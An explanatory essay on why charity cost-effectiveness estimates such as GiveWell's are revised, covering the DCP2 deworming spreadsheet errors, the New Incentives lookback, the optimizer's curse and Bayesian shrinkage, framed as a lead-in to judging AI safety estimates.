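# Downward revision of charity cost-effectiveness estimates and what it says about AI safety estimates

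## What a cost-effectiveness estimate is and how it gets revised

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a figure for how much good is done per unit of money, such as the dollars a charity spends for each death it averts. Health economists produce these estimates to help governments choose between treatments, and charity evaluators use them to steer donations. Analysts who rechecked published estimates often cut the estimated benefit, sometimes by half and in one influential case by a factor of about 100. Most of the large errors had made the programme look better than it was.

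Some donors and researchers now make similar calculations for AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A charity that hands out bed nets can count the nets and survey whether children sleep under them, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a research grant prevented. Health estimates often shrank despite having better data, which raises the question of how much to trust the estimates for AI safety. The answer depends largely on why the health estimates changed, because only some of the changes reflect badly on the original estimates.

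### Building the figure

In an invented example, a charity receives $100,000 to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Reaching one child costs $10, including the net, transport and staff, so the money reaches 10,000 children. Only 80% of them, or 8,000, sleep under the net. Without nets, 1 in 100 of these 8,000 children would die of malaria over the two years that a net lasts, which is 80 deaths. A net halves the risk, so the nets prevent 40 deaths. But half of the children would have got a net anyway, from the government or another donor, so the charity can take credit for averting only 20 deaths. Dividing $100,000 by 20 gives $5,000 per death averted.

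As a formula:

cost per death averted = cost per child reached ÷ (share who use the net × baseline risk of death × effect of the net × share who would otherwise have gone without)

= $10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5) = $5,000

Because the inputs are multiplied together, errors in them multiply too. Suppose the charity assumed that 80% of the children use their nets and that nets cut the risk by 50%. If a survey then finds that 40% use them, and a new trial finds that nets cut the risk by 25%, each correction halves the estimate, and together they reduce it to a quarter of the original.

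| Step | Original inputs | Two inputs halved |
|---|---|---|
| Children reached at $10 each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Children who sleep under the net | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Malaria deaths expected among them without nets | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths the nets prevent | 40 | 10 |
| Deaths averted after subtracting what would have happened anyway | 20 | 5 |
| Cost per death averted | $5,000 | $20,000 |

Each dollar now does a quarter as much good as first estimated. The revision factor is the new estimate of good done per dollar divided by the old one, here 0.25, and anything below 1 is a downward revision. Several small corrections can also produce a large revision, because they multiply. If all four inputs inside the brackets turned out a fifth lower than the charity had assumed, the revision factor would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

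Real estimates follow the same chain. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator, estimated the effect of a 2020 grant for nets in Guinea, where $4,500 paid for 1,001 nets. About 795 of them would be in use, covering 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would normally die in a year from any cause, and the nets would lower that to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net protects people, this came to 1.3 lives saved, which GiveWell reduced to 1.0 because it expected other funders to move some of their money elsewhere in response.

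The easiest way to make a charity look cost-effective is to leave steps out of the estimate. GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on the campaign Nothing But Nets, which told donors that a $10 net can save a life. Anyone who takes that literally is assuming that every child given a net uses it and would otherwise have died, that nets never fail, and that no one else would have supplied them. Even in very good programmes, achieving a result costs far more than providing an item. GiveWell (2021) estimates that delivering a net costs about $6 and saving a life with nets costs about $5,500.

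The last step in the chain, usually the hardest to measure, is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the money or programme. The philosopher Leif Wenar criticised an early GiveWell estimate of $820 per life saved on this ground, in a 2010 passage that GiveWell reprinted on its own site. The estimate was based on the number of nets, the chance that people used them, the chance that a net in use saved a life, and the budget. Wenar pointed out that UNICEF, the Red Cross and the health ministry were also distributing nets in Madagascar, the country where the charity looked most cost-effective, so one of them might have supplied the same net. GiveWell now models this explicitly, and the adjustment can be large. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a 2026 grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expected the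 grant to lead to the distribution of 92 million nets, but judged that half would have reached people anyway. It estimated that the grant would avert 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. If it had counted all 92 million nets, the grant would have looked about twice as cost-effective.

### GiveWell and its units

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches programmes in poor countries and recommends where donors should give. In the year to January 2026, it raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programmes, which it expects to save 86,000 lives. Much of the known record of revisions comes from GiveWell's own disclosures, because it publishes its models, its changes to them and many of its mistakes, while outsiders can't count the revisions of organisations that don't publish their workings.

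Comparing a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents blindness requires a common unit. Health economists mostly use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In the simplest version, a person's death at 30 counts as 40 DALYs if they would otherwise have lived to 70. A year of illness counts as part of a DALY. GiveWell cites weights from a 2000 study of the global burden of disease under which a year of blindness equals 0.6 lost years, so preventing ten years of blindness averts 6 DALYs. GiveWell notes that the World Health Organization uses the DALY as its main measure of disease burden.

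GiveWell uses a broader scale because many of its programmes also raise incomes. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and, in its 2023 model for nets, a value of 116 to averting the death of a child under five. It states results as multiples of a benchmark, roughly its older estimate of the good done by giving cash to very poor people. A programme at 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as that benchmark. The minimum for funding has been 6x since May 2026, according to a GiveWell page last updated in September 2026 (GiveWell 2023).

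GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) rates a cost of about $3,400 per child death averted in Uganda at 10x, before other benefits and adjustments. On that scale, the invented charity, at $5,000 per death averted, would score about 7x and qualify for funding. If two of its inputs were halved, it would fall below 2x.

The Uganda model also shows how uncertain the inputs are. GiveWell's best guess was 15.5x after it added benefits such as higher earnings in later life, which made up about a third of the main benefits, and subtracted for other funders' reactions. Its staff put the yearly malaria death rate among children without nets at 0.3% to 0.9%. This range covered only the middle half of what they thought plausible, so they saw an even chance that the true rate lay outside it. Varying only that input across the range gives results from 8x to 21x.

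### Why a figure changes

Some revisions correct mistakes, which can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In 2018 GiveWell found an error in its earlier cost figures for the END Fund, a charity that pays for pills against intestinal worms. Fixing it lowered the cost per person from $0.94 to $0.81 and raised the cost-effectiveness estimate from 4.1x to 4.8x, according to GiveWell's log of model changes (2018).

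New evidence can also change an estimate. The case for deworming rests heavily on one Kenyan experiment whose participants researchers have followed into adulthood. When the 20-year survey found smaller economic gains than the surveys at 10 and 15 years, GiveWell (2019) cut its estimate of the effect by roughly 25%. The earlier estimate contained no calculation error, but it now appeared too high, and a donor who used it in 2018 had relied on an unreliable figure.

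An estimate can also be revised because the world has changed. New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums for bringing infants to be vaccinated, spent about $20 per child, when GiveWell had expected $40. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* attributes the difference to economies of scale, savings by the charity and the devaluation of the Nigerian naira, which made donors' dollars go further. GiveWell had not worked out how much each contributed. Any part of the difference due to devaluation is consistent with the original estimate having been sound for the prices of its day, but if economies of scale explain some of it, GiveWell had misjudged something about the programme.

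Some changes in the world, such as a scheduled election, are foreseeable, and failing to allow for them counts as a mistake. At the webinar recorded in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the researcher Adam Salisbury contrasted the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted a grant in Tanzania, with a presidential election that delayed a vaccine rollout in Kenya. He said GiveWell could hardly have predicted the pandemic but should have seen the election coming.

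Finally, an estimate may change because its unit or scope changes, even if the programme stays the same. In November 2018 GiveWell began to subtract 5% from its estimate for cash transfers, in case they harmed people who did not receive them. Cash was the benchmark, so every other charity's multiple rose by 5.3%, although GiveWell had learned nothing new about those charities. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that cash transfers did three to four times as much good as it had thought, but it kept the benchmark at its old value. Updating it would have made every other programme appear to fall by two thirds or more. Changes in value judgments have the same effect. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, at one point doubled the weight it placed on health relative to income, which made health programmes look better compared with programmes that raise earnings.

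Corrected mistakes and new evidence show that the old figure was unreliable when its makers published it. Movements in prices and changes of unit or scope, taken alone, do not. In practice the causes come mixed together, as happened in 2018 to GiveWell's estimate for the vitamin A programme of Helen Keller International, which helps governments give supplements to young children. These were the larger steps:

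| Change during 2018 | Before and after | Revision factor | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New analysis raises cost per child from $0.75 to $1.35 | 8.7x to 5.1x | 0.58 | New evidence |
| Death rates for a new list of countries | 5.1x to 4.1x | 0.80 | Scope |
| Vitamin A deficiency and causes of death by country | 4.1x to 3.1x | 0.75 | Mostly scope |
| Death rates adjusted to a world without supplements | 3.1x to 3.5x | 1.14 | Correction of method |
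| Possible long-term benefits included | 3.5x to 5.2x | 1.50 | Scope |
| Staff update their value judgments | 5.2x to 5.8x | 1.13 | Unit |
| Cash benchmark lowered by 5% | 5.8x to 6.1x | 1.05 | Unit |

The estimate went from 8.8x in the spring to 6.1x at the end of November, including a few tiny changes. The cost data alone had removed more than 40% of the estimated value, and much of the later recovery came from a benefit that GiveWell had previously left out for lack of strong evidence and itself called speculative. A reader who saw only the first and last estimates would miss this and conclude from the revision factor of 0.69 that the programme had done somewhat worse than expected. The label on the cost data is also debatable, because GiveWell's entry does not separate a real rise in costs from a poor earlier measurement.

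### Bias and noise

One revision reveals little about the next estimate, but many revisions together can reveal two kinds of error. Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average, while noise goes in both directions and averages out across many estimates.

Suppose an evaluator rechecks four old estimates and finds revision factors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, all because of mistakes or new evidence. Because revision factors multiply, the right average is the geometric mean (here the fourth root of their product), which is about 0.53. This is a sign that the estimates are biased upward, and a donor could reasonably cut the evaluator's next one to about half before acting on it. A second evaluator finds factors of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the old estimates were too low, but their geometric mean is 1. Halving this evaluator's next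 estimate would add an error. A donor should instead give it less weight and rely more on whatever else is known about the programme, which statisticians call shrinkage. Four cases are far too few to establish either pattern in practice.

Noise in an estimate matters most near the funding cutoff. Alex Cohen, who leads GiveWell's reviews of past grants, said in the same webinar that the error around an 8x estimate is far wider than its gap from a 10x bar, though it is tempting to treat the estimate as precise and turn the programme down. The estimate for the New Incentives grant had hovered around the funding bar before the grant turned out about twice as good as forecast.

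Bias can do little harm when all the estimates being compared share it. If every figure on a list is twice as high as it should be, the best programme still comes first, and GiveWell says it produces its estimates largely to compare grants with one another. But when a donor compares an estimate for bed nets with one for AI safety research, the two may be biased in different directions or by different amounts, because different people produced them using different methods.

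## Calculation errors and the deworming figure that was wrong by a factor of about 100

Calculation errors are the easiest cause of revision to judge, because correcting one takes no new evidence about the programme. The best-known example concerns deworming, in which schools give children cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. In 2006 the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, or DCP2, put the cost of treating worms that spread through soil at $3.41 per DALY averted. GiveWell later obtained the spreadsheet behind that figure. Its *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, published in September 2011, reported that correcting five errors in the spreadsheet raised the cost to $326.43.

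### Getting hold of the spreadsheet

DCP2 had excellent credentials. The World Bank, the US National Institutes of Health, the World Health Organization and the Population Reference Bureau produced it, mostly with a $3.5 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which gave another $4.4 million to publicise the findings. The chapter on worms had 18 authors, including many of the world's leading specialists. DCP2 ranked deworming second only to hygiene promotion, estimating that $1 spent on deworming produced as much health as about $34 spent on family planning or more than $90 spent on treating drug-resistant tuberculosis.

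An article in *The Lancet* and the most-cited paper in *International Health* both cited the estimate. REACH, a consortium working to end child hunger, cited it in a report that listed deworming among 11 interventions to promote. Charity evaluators also used it, including Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, and GiveWell itself.

GiveWell became suspicious because $3.41 didn't fit what it knew about the costs and effects of the pills, and because another study had estimated $280. A year earlier, it had also learned of a misprint in DCP2's estimate for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by a different kind of worm. One page listed the cost of treatment as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, but the correct figures, $336 to $692, appeared more than 400 pages earlier in the book. GiveWell also had a practical reason to check, because it was considering whether to recommend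 the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity.

The search took months and involved six scholars. Peter Hotez, the chapter's lead author, referred GiveWell to a colleague, who referred it to two more. Unsure whether it would ever see the calculation, GiveWell asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to build his own estimate from the references the scholars had supplied. His cost per DALY came out far higher than $3.41, even though he used the inputs they had suggested. The scholars then sent the spreadsheet, along with a poorly labelled table of how common each symptom was, but they disagreed about what the table's numbers meant. GiveWell settled the matter only by finding another scholar who had worked on the table and still had the unpublished paper it came from.

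### The five errors

For a population of schoolchildren, the spreadsheet estimated how many had each symptom of infection and assumed that treatment would relieve the symptoms for exactly one year. It multiplied the number of cases of each symptom by the symptom's disability weight, which is the fraction of a DALY counted for a year with that symptom. It then added the results and divided the cost of treatment by the total.

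Nearly all the benefit came from a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. In the figures for Latin America, 45,060 out of 208,530 children aged 5 to 14 had it, or about 22%, and its disability weight was 0.463, compared with 0.6 for blindness. Taken literally, these figures mean that more than one child in five was almost as disabled as a blind person, and that a pill restored normal functioning for a year. GiveWell calculated that across the region's 110 million children of that age, this one symptom would account for 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official estimate for roundworm in the same children, counting every symptom, was 31,000.

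Two of the errors made the symptom look too common. The table gave 4,506 children per 100,000 as being at risk of the impairment, but the spreadsheet counted all of them as having it. According to the unpublished paper, only about 5% of the children at risk suffer from it in a given year, so this error multiplied the cases by about 20. The spreadsheet also applied the figure for a million children, 45,060, to a million people of all ages, of whom only 208,530 were children aged 5 to 14. This inflated the rate by a further factor of 4.8.

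The third error, in the disability weight, came from the Global Burden of Disease, the standard reference for such weights. Both editions had swapped two of the weights for roundworm. The spreadsheet's authors had correctly copied the 0.463 listed for cognitive impairment, but that figure belonged to blockage of the intestines, and the right weight was 0.024. The swap made the impairment look 19 times too severe. Colin Mathers, one of the reference work's authors, confirmed the swap to GiveWell and said he and his colleagues had already noticed it and corrected it in the spreadsheets for the World Health Organization's estimates.

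Together, the three errors overstated the harm from this symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The spreadsheet's inputs give a loss of about 100,000 DALYs a year per million children (216,000 cases at a weight of 0.463), while the corrected inputs give 54 (2,253 cases at 0.024).

The last two errors concerned whipworm, another soil-transmitted worm. In the spreadsheet, the weights themselves were swapped, so cognitive impairment had the weight of severe dysentery (0.116 to 0.138) and dysentery had the weight of cognitive impairment (0.024). The spreadsheet also listed the duration of the dysentery as 0.05 years, or about 18 days, when the unpublished paper suggests 12 months. GiveWell thinks this happened because 0.05 years is the right duration for the intestinal blockage that roundworm causes.

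In November 2011, GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* listed the result at several stages of correction. The table below adds $515, a figure from the discussion under the September post.

| Errors corrected | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| None | $3.41 |
| Roundworm weights only | $23.92 |
| Risk read as illness, population base, whipworm weights | $256 |
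| Risk read as illness, population base, roundworm weights | $515 |
| All except the duration of whipworm dysentery | $529 |
| All five | $326.43 |

The swapped whipworm weights made deworming look better in the original spreadsheet by overstating the harm from whipworm nearly fourfold. GiveWell notes that once the main errors are fixed, correcting the swap makes deworming look better, because the dysentery gets its full weight. The table suggests that this also depends on how long the dysentery lasts. When it lasted 18 days, correcting the weights raised the cost from $515 to $529. The cost fell to $326 only when the dysentery lasted 12 months.

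The table also helps to explain how an error of 1,850 times in the main symptom could change the total by only 96 times. At $3.41 per DALY, $1,000 averts 293 DALYs. Even if roundworm impairment had accounted for every one of them, dividing by 1,850 would leave just 0.16. But at the corrected cost, $1,000 still averts about 3.1 DALYs, so about 95% of the remaining benefit must come from symptoms that had barely counted in the original. (The multiple of 1,850 is for Latin America and varies somewhat with the share of children in a region's population.)

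### How far the best estimate fell

GiveWell thought the corrected figure of $326.43 per DALY was too harsh, so the correction did not mean that deworming was 96 times less cost-effective than people had believed. DCP2 had deliberately counted only short-term effects, although the cognitive impairment lasts for life once it develops, and the unpublished paper implied that 3% of the children at risk newly acquire it each year. DCP2 had also credited a prevented death with only one extra year of life. When GiveWell counted lifelong effects, the cost fell to an average of $138.28 per DALY, with regional figures ranging from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

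Sinick's independent estimate was lower still, at $82.54, mostly because he put the cost of treating a child at 8.5 cents, while DCP2 used 22.5 cents. For schistosomiasis he got $28 to $70, compared with DCP2's $336 to $692. He followed more recent literature in treating the disease as roughly four to eight times as severe as DCP2 had, and he assumed generic drugs throughout.

GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, which is 9 to 23 times as expensive as $3.41. That comparison may be too unfavourable, because the range closely matches Sinick's results for treating both kinds of worm together, and DCP2's published cost for combined treatment was $8 to $19. Compared with that cost, the best estimate was about four times worse. The calculation errors alone had a revision factor of about 0.01, but the factor for GiveWell's best estimate was closer to 0.25, because judgments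 about severity, drug prices and lasting effects offset much of the corrections.

Deworming still fell a great deal in the ranking. The corrected DCP2 figures placed it level with treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, or with family planning if long-term effects are counted, and well behind vaccines and bed nets. But GiveWell continued to consider deworming highly promising, partly for reasons outside these figures, such as possible effects on adult incomes. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative became its second-ranked charity that same year, according to GiveWell's online list of its mistakes.

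The corrected spreadsheet also contained errors. In its first email to the spreadsheet's author, GiveWell had missed the wrong duration for whipworm dysentery and had made substantial mistakes in adding long-term effects. Just over a year later, a supporter rechecked the files and described the results in *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness*. Barry found another error in the DCP2 spreadsheet, in its sheet on schistosomiasis, but it was much smaller than those of 2011 and did not affect GiveWell's later work. In GiveWell's own spreadsheet, a formula divided the burden of schistosomiasis wrongly between types of symptom. Fixing it changed some intermediate figures substantially but the final estimates by only about 10%. Barry also disagreed with several of GiveWell's assumptions, but some of his changes raised the estimates and others lowered them, so they nearly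 cancelled out. He still thought he could be persuaded that his own estimates were too high or too low by a factor of five.

### What to conclude about other estimates

The errors made GiveWell reluctant to put any weight on a DCP2 figure that it could not check in full. It argued that a worm specialist who looked at the calculation would have spotted the problem, so evidently no independent specialist had looked. The same concern applied to the rest of the book, because the people who produced the deworming estimate had apparently also written the book's chapter on cost-effectiveness.

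The figure had been in print for five years, and GiveWell suggested reasons why nobody had noticed the error. A cost per DALY is hard to compare with everyday knowledge of a disease, so readers who want to test one have to check the calculation itself. The specialists best placed to do that often lack the time, or don't know the DALY framework and the software well enough. In most fields, people who use a badly wrong figure eventually get strange results, but in aid they can go on using one indefinitely. More precision would not necessarily help, because a more detailed model is harder for outsiders to check. GiveWell therefore leaned towards making rough estimates, giving them a limited role, and focusing on finding good evidence.

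Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, thought this went too far. In the comments below the September post, he wrote that before the discovery he might have given a 3% chance that simple computational errors had thrown off another highly rated DCP2 estimate by a factor of 100, and a 10% chance for a factor of 10. He now put those chances at 10% and 30%. He still thought the estimates were reliable enough to be an important tool, but he would try to obtain or reproduce the calculations behind any estimate before using it.

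GiveWell replied that these probabilities were a bigger problem than they sounded. About 69% of all DCP2 estimates were within a factor of 10 of the average, and more than 97% were within a factor of 100. If errors were as common as Beckstead supposed, they could explain the entire spread, and every intervention might be equally cost-effective. This argument holds only if Beckstead's error rates apply to all DCP2 estimates, but he gave them for highly rated interventions, where GiveWell agreed that errors are more likely.

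William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can then known as William Crouch, accepted that DCP2 had lost its authority. But he argued that one unreliable source was not a reason to distrust cost-effectiveness estimates in general. If simple checks could improve the estimates so much, he said, the world should spend more on producing estimates. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that $3.5 million was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid, and suggested paying independent teams to attack existing estimates, starting with the highest-ranked. GiveWell conceded that such teams would largely eliminate this kind of error, but said a model would still be either too simple to trust or too complicated for specialists to follow.

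Crouch also argued that someone who looks only for reasons to lower an estimate will find some even if the estimate is sound, so what they find matters only if it is worse than expected. He suspected that an equally determined search for errors in the other direction, or for benefits that DCP2 had left out, would have made deworming look better. GiveWell answered that it had not set out to debunk anything and had corrected errors in both directions, as the drop from $515 to $326 showed. This is a good defense of the corrections to this spreadsheet, but GiveWell had picked the spreadsheet partly because its result looked too good. The case therefore shows that a huge error can survive in a prestigious publication, but not how often that happens or which way such errors usually go.

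GiveWell later built more detailed models than its 2011 position suggested it would, and ran into the problem it had described. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell has made short versions of its models, 15 to 25 lines long, for all its top charities, but has not made substantial progress in simplifying the full models.

### How common such errors are

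Spreadsheet errors are common enough that finding some in DCP2 should not have been a surprise. *Implementing parallel spreadsheet models for health policy decisions* reports that researchers introduced 58 unintended errors into 2,208 new or changed cells, or about 3%, while making three revisions to an HIV policy model in three parallel versions. The rate reached 8% in one revision, and most of the errors were references to the wrong cell. At 3% per cell, and if errors occur independently, a modeller who fills in 100 cells has a better than 90% chance of making at least one mistake. The effect of such mistakes varies widely, from Barry's 10% to DCP2's factor of 96.

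Outsiders can catch such mistakes only if they can see the model, and many published models are nearly as opaque as DCP2's. *A systematic review of whole disease models for informing healthcare resource allocation* covers 44 models that represent an entire disease and its treatment. The publications on 19 of them gave no details of the model's structure, and those on 10 gave no source for the treatment effectiveness figures. The reviewers judged that 35 of the 44 had very serious limitations.

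Other researchers have tested whether someone else can get a paper's published results from the same data and analysis. Success rates vary widely and come mainly from outside health economics. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* cites a check of 24 papers at a political science journal, in which only four ran easily without error and 58% gave results that differed from the published ones. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* reports that 54% of 177 attempts to repeat earlier studies succeeded. Reanalysing data is closer to rechecking a spreadsheet, and 89% of the 35 attempts that did this succeeded. *Reproducibility of published model-based cancer drug cost-effectiveness analyses*, a 2025 plan to test cancer-drug models in the same way, suggests that cost-effectiveness research may be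 particularly vulnerable to reproducibility problems.

These rates support the view that most complicated estimates contain mistakes, but they don't show how many are wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Beckstead's figures for errors that large are still guesses. When reviewers examine models in detail, arithmetic may not be their main complaint. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* looked at models that drug companies had submitted for cancer drugs in Canada. The most common issue, affecting 50 uses of the drugs, was that the company had modelled patients over an implausibly long period. The second most common, affecting 36 uses, was the values placed on patients' quality of life. Both are matters of judgment that checking the formulas would not reveal.

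There is no inherent reason for a formula error to favour the programme, and the mistakes that GiveWell lists on its website went both ways. In November 2018 it counted one funding gap twice and recommended $100,000 too much for a deworming charity. In the same spreadsheet it left out a malaria charity's overheads, so it underestimated how much money the charity could use by $480,000. Until late 2023 it also used some raw data in its models without checking whether the results were plausible. One calculation implied that the rotavirus vaccine prevents almost no deaths from diarrhoea in India, although a trial there had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. This result was implausible, like DCP2's figure of 22% of children with severe impairment, but it made the programme look worse rather than better.

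### An error that hid half the benefit

GiveWell's most striking recent correction was also upward. On 9 July 2025 it published its lookback on New Incentives, the Nigerian vaccination charity whose costs had fallen by half. The original version, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), estimated that $120 million in grants had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. GiveWell had divided each year's grants by that year's average cost per death averted and added up the results. It estimated that the total would have been about 17,000 if the cost per child had stayed at its 2020 level.

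Two days later Nick Laing, a doctor who runs health centres in rural Uganda, posted a 90-minute check of the 27,000 estimate, which he thought looked high. The charity had enrolled 1.5 million children, and 19% of them, or 285,000, would not otherwise have been vaccinated. For the estimate to be right, vaccination had to save 9.5% of those 285,000 children, and Laing thought it could save about 5% at most. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that 1.5 million was the enrolment for a single year. The grants would cover about 6.3 million children by 2026, which raised Laing's upper limit to roughly 60,000 deaths prevented.

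On 21 July GiveWell discovered that the 27,000 figure was too low rather than too high. It had made a mistake in estimating the cost per death averted, and the corrected total was about 45,000, or 1.7 times the original. GiveWell also decided that it had been misleading to present the whole $120 million as a record of past results, since the charity had not yet spent all of it. The revised lookback covers only the first $17 million, which GiveWell now estimates averted 7,900 deaths, up from the 4,300 it expected when it made the grant.

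Laing's method could not have exposed the mistake, because 27,000 and 45,000 are both below the upper limit of 60,000. He was testing for exaggeration, just as GiveWell had opened the deworming spreadsheet because $3.41 looked too cheap. An estimate that understates cost-effectiveness is less likely to be checked this way, and if it leads an evaluator to reject a programme, there may be no grant to review later.

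## Selection and why the best-looking estimates tend to fall

Errors in a set of estimates can mislead a donor even when they cancel out on average, because donors fund the charity with the highest estimate. An estimate is more likely to be the highest if its errors make the charity look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated even if every estimate is unbiased.

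### Ten equally good charities

Suppose ten charities all do the same amount of good per dollar. An evaluator who doesn't know this estimates each one separately, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors are normally distributed on a log10 scale with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of 2, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between half and twice the true value.

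The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top estimate is therefore typically too high by 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 on the log scale, which is a factor of 10^0.46, or about 2.9. A donor who picks that charity expects about 2.9 times as much good as the money will do. A perfectly accurate recheck would give a revision factor of about 0.35, even though the evaluator's method had no bias.

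The effect grows with the number of charities and with the noise in the estimates:

| Charities compared | Top estimate, in standard deviations above the truth | Times too good, if the standard deviation is 0.3 | Times too good, if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 | 18 |

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, because a truly better option can rank first without luck. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options. When all three were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When their true values were one standard deviation apart, the shortfall was 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it was 0.07. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error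 in the simulation. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler noted that the curse is substantially larger, and fades more slowly, than they had first reported.

A choice affected by the curse can still be a good one. In the example, any of the ten charities would have been as good a choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the mistake is believing the estimate for the chosen option. He compares it to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs. The inflated estimate does harm when a donor compares it with something outside the list, such as a fixed funding bar or a well-studied alternative.

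Whether an estimate is unbiased also depends on the scale, for the same reason that revision factors need a geometric mean. In the ten-charity example, a single estimate has no bias on the log scale, but in ordinary units it averages 27% too high even before selection. Russell (2022) makes this point in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* about estimates of very small probabilities, which can be wrong by several factors of ten.

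### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a piece of evidence and combine it with a prior before choosing. If both the prior and the error are normal, the result (called the posterior) has a simple form:

posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the options truly differ, and the error variance measures how noisy the estimate is.

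To derive the formula, let m be the prior mean, P the prior variance, x the estimate and E the error variance. The prior probability of a true value t is proportional to exp(−(t − m)²/2P), and the chance of the estimate x given t is proportional to exp(−(x − t)²/2E). By Bayes' rule, the probability of t given x is proportional to the product of the two, which is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where (t − m)²/P + (x − t)²/E is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − m)/P = (x − t)/E, and solving for t gives m + (x − m) × P/(P + E). The variance of the new curve is PE/(P + E).

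Estimates across many options have a total variance of P + E, but only P comes from real differences between the options. So on average, only the fraction P/(P + E) of an estimate's lead over the typical option is real. The charities in the ten-charity example don't differ at all, so P and w are both zero, and the formula correctly shrinks every estimate to the same value.

Suppose that options do differ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and that estimation error has the same standard deviation. Then w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. An estimate of 100 times the typical option is 2 above the prior mean on the log scale. Shrinkage halves this to 1, which is 10 times the typical option.

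That figure of 10 is a median, so the option is as likely to be better than this as worse. The mean is about 14, because the true value could exceed 10 by much more than it could fall short. The remaining standard deviation is 0.35 on the log scale, which makes the mean 1.39 times the median. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean, but should still expect the option to do only about a seventh of the good in the original estimate. The plausible range is about 2 to 49 times the typical option.

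### Why Karnofsky would not take estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, applied this reasoning to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiplied together a series of guesses, admitted the result was very rough, and still took it at face value because it was as likely to be too low as too high. He argued that this approach gives a well-supported estimate no advantage over a wild guess. Under this approach, someone who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

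One of Karnofsky's targets was an argument William Crouch made in 2010 for the charity Deworm the World. Crouch supposed that the 26% of its budget outside its main programmes was wasted, which raised DCP2's estimate of $3.4 per DALY to $4.6, and concluded that the charity still looked excellent. Karnofsky objected that such discounts look cautious but bear no relation to how noisy the estimate is. A month later, GiveWell published its corrections to the $3.4 figure.

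Most people would trust a restaurant averaging 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over one averaging 5 stars from three. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, while one with a hundred gets 4.88. This is the same kind of shrinkage, with the number of reviews measuring how reliable the estimate is.

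Karnofsky then considered rough estimates whose error grows with their size. He measured a charity's value in standard deviations above the average charity, so the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error in an estimate of X also has a standard deviation of X, the formula gives an adjusted estimate of X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 2 to 0.4, and an estimate of 10 to about 0.1. Above 1, a higher estimate should therefore lower the value a donor expects from the charity.

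Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but doubted that the error grows so quickly. If the error grows only with the square root of X, one of Ord's suggestions, the formula becomes X/(X + 1), and a higher estimate always produces a higher adjusted estimate. Karnofsky replied that with back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the charity is really no better than average should stay the same however high the estimate is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. Neither had data on how errors actually grow.

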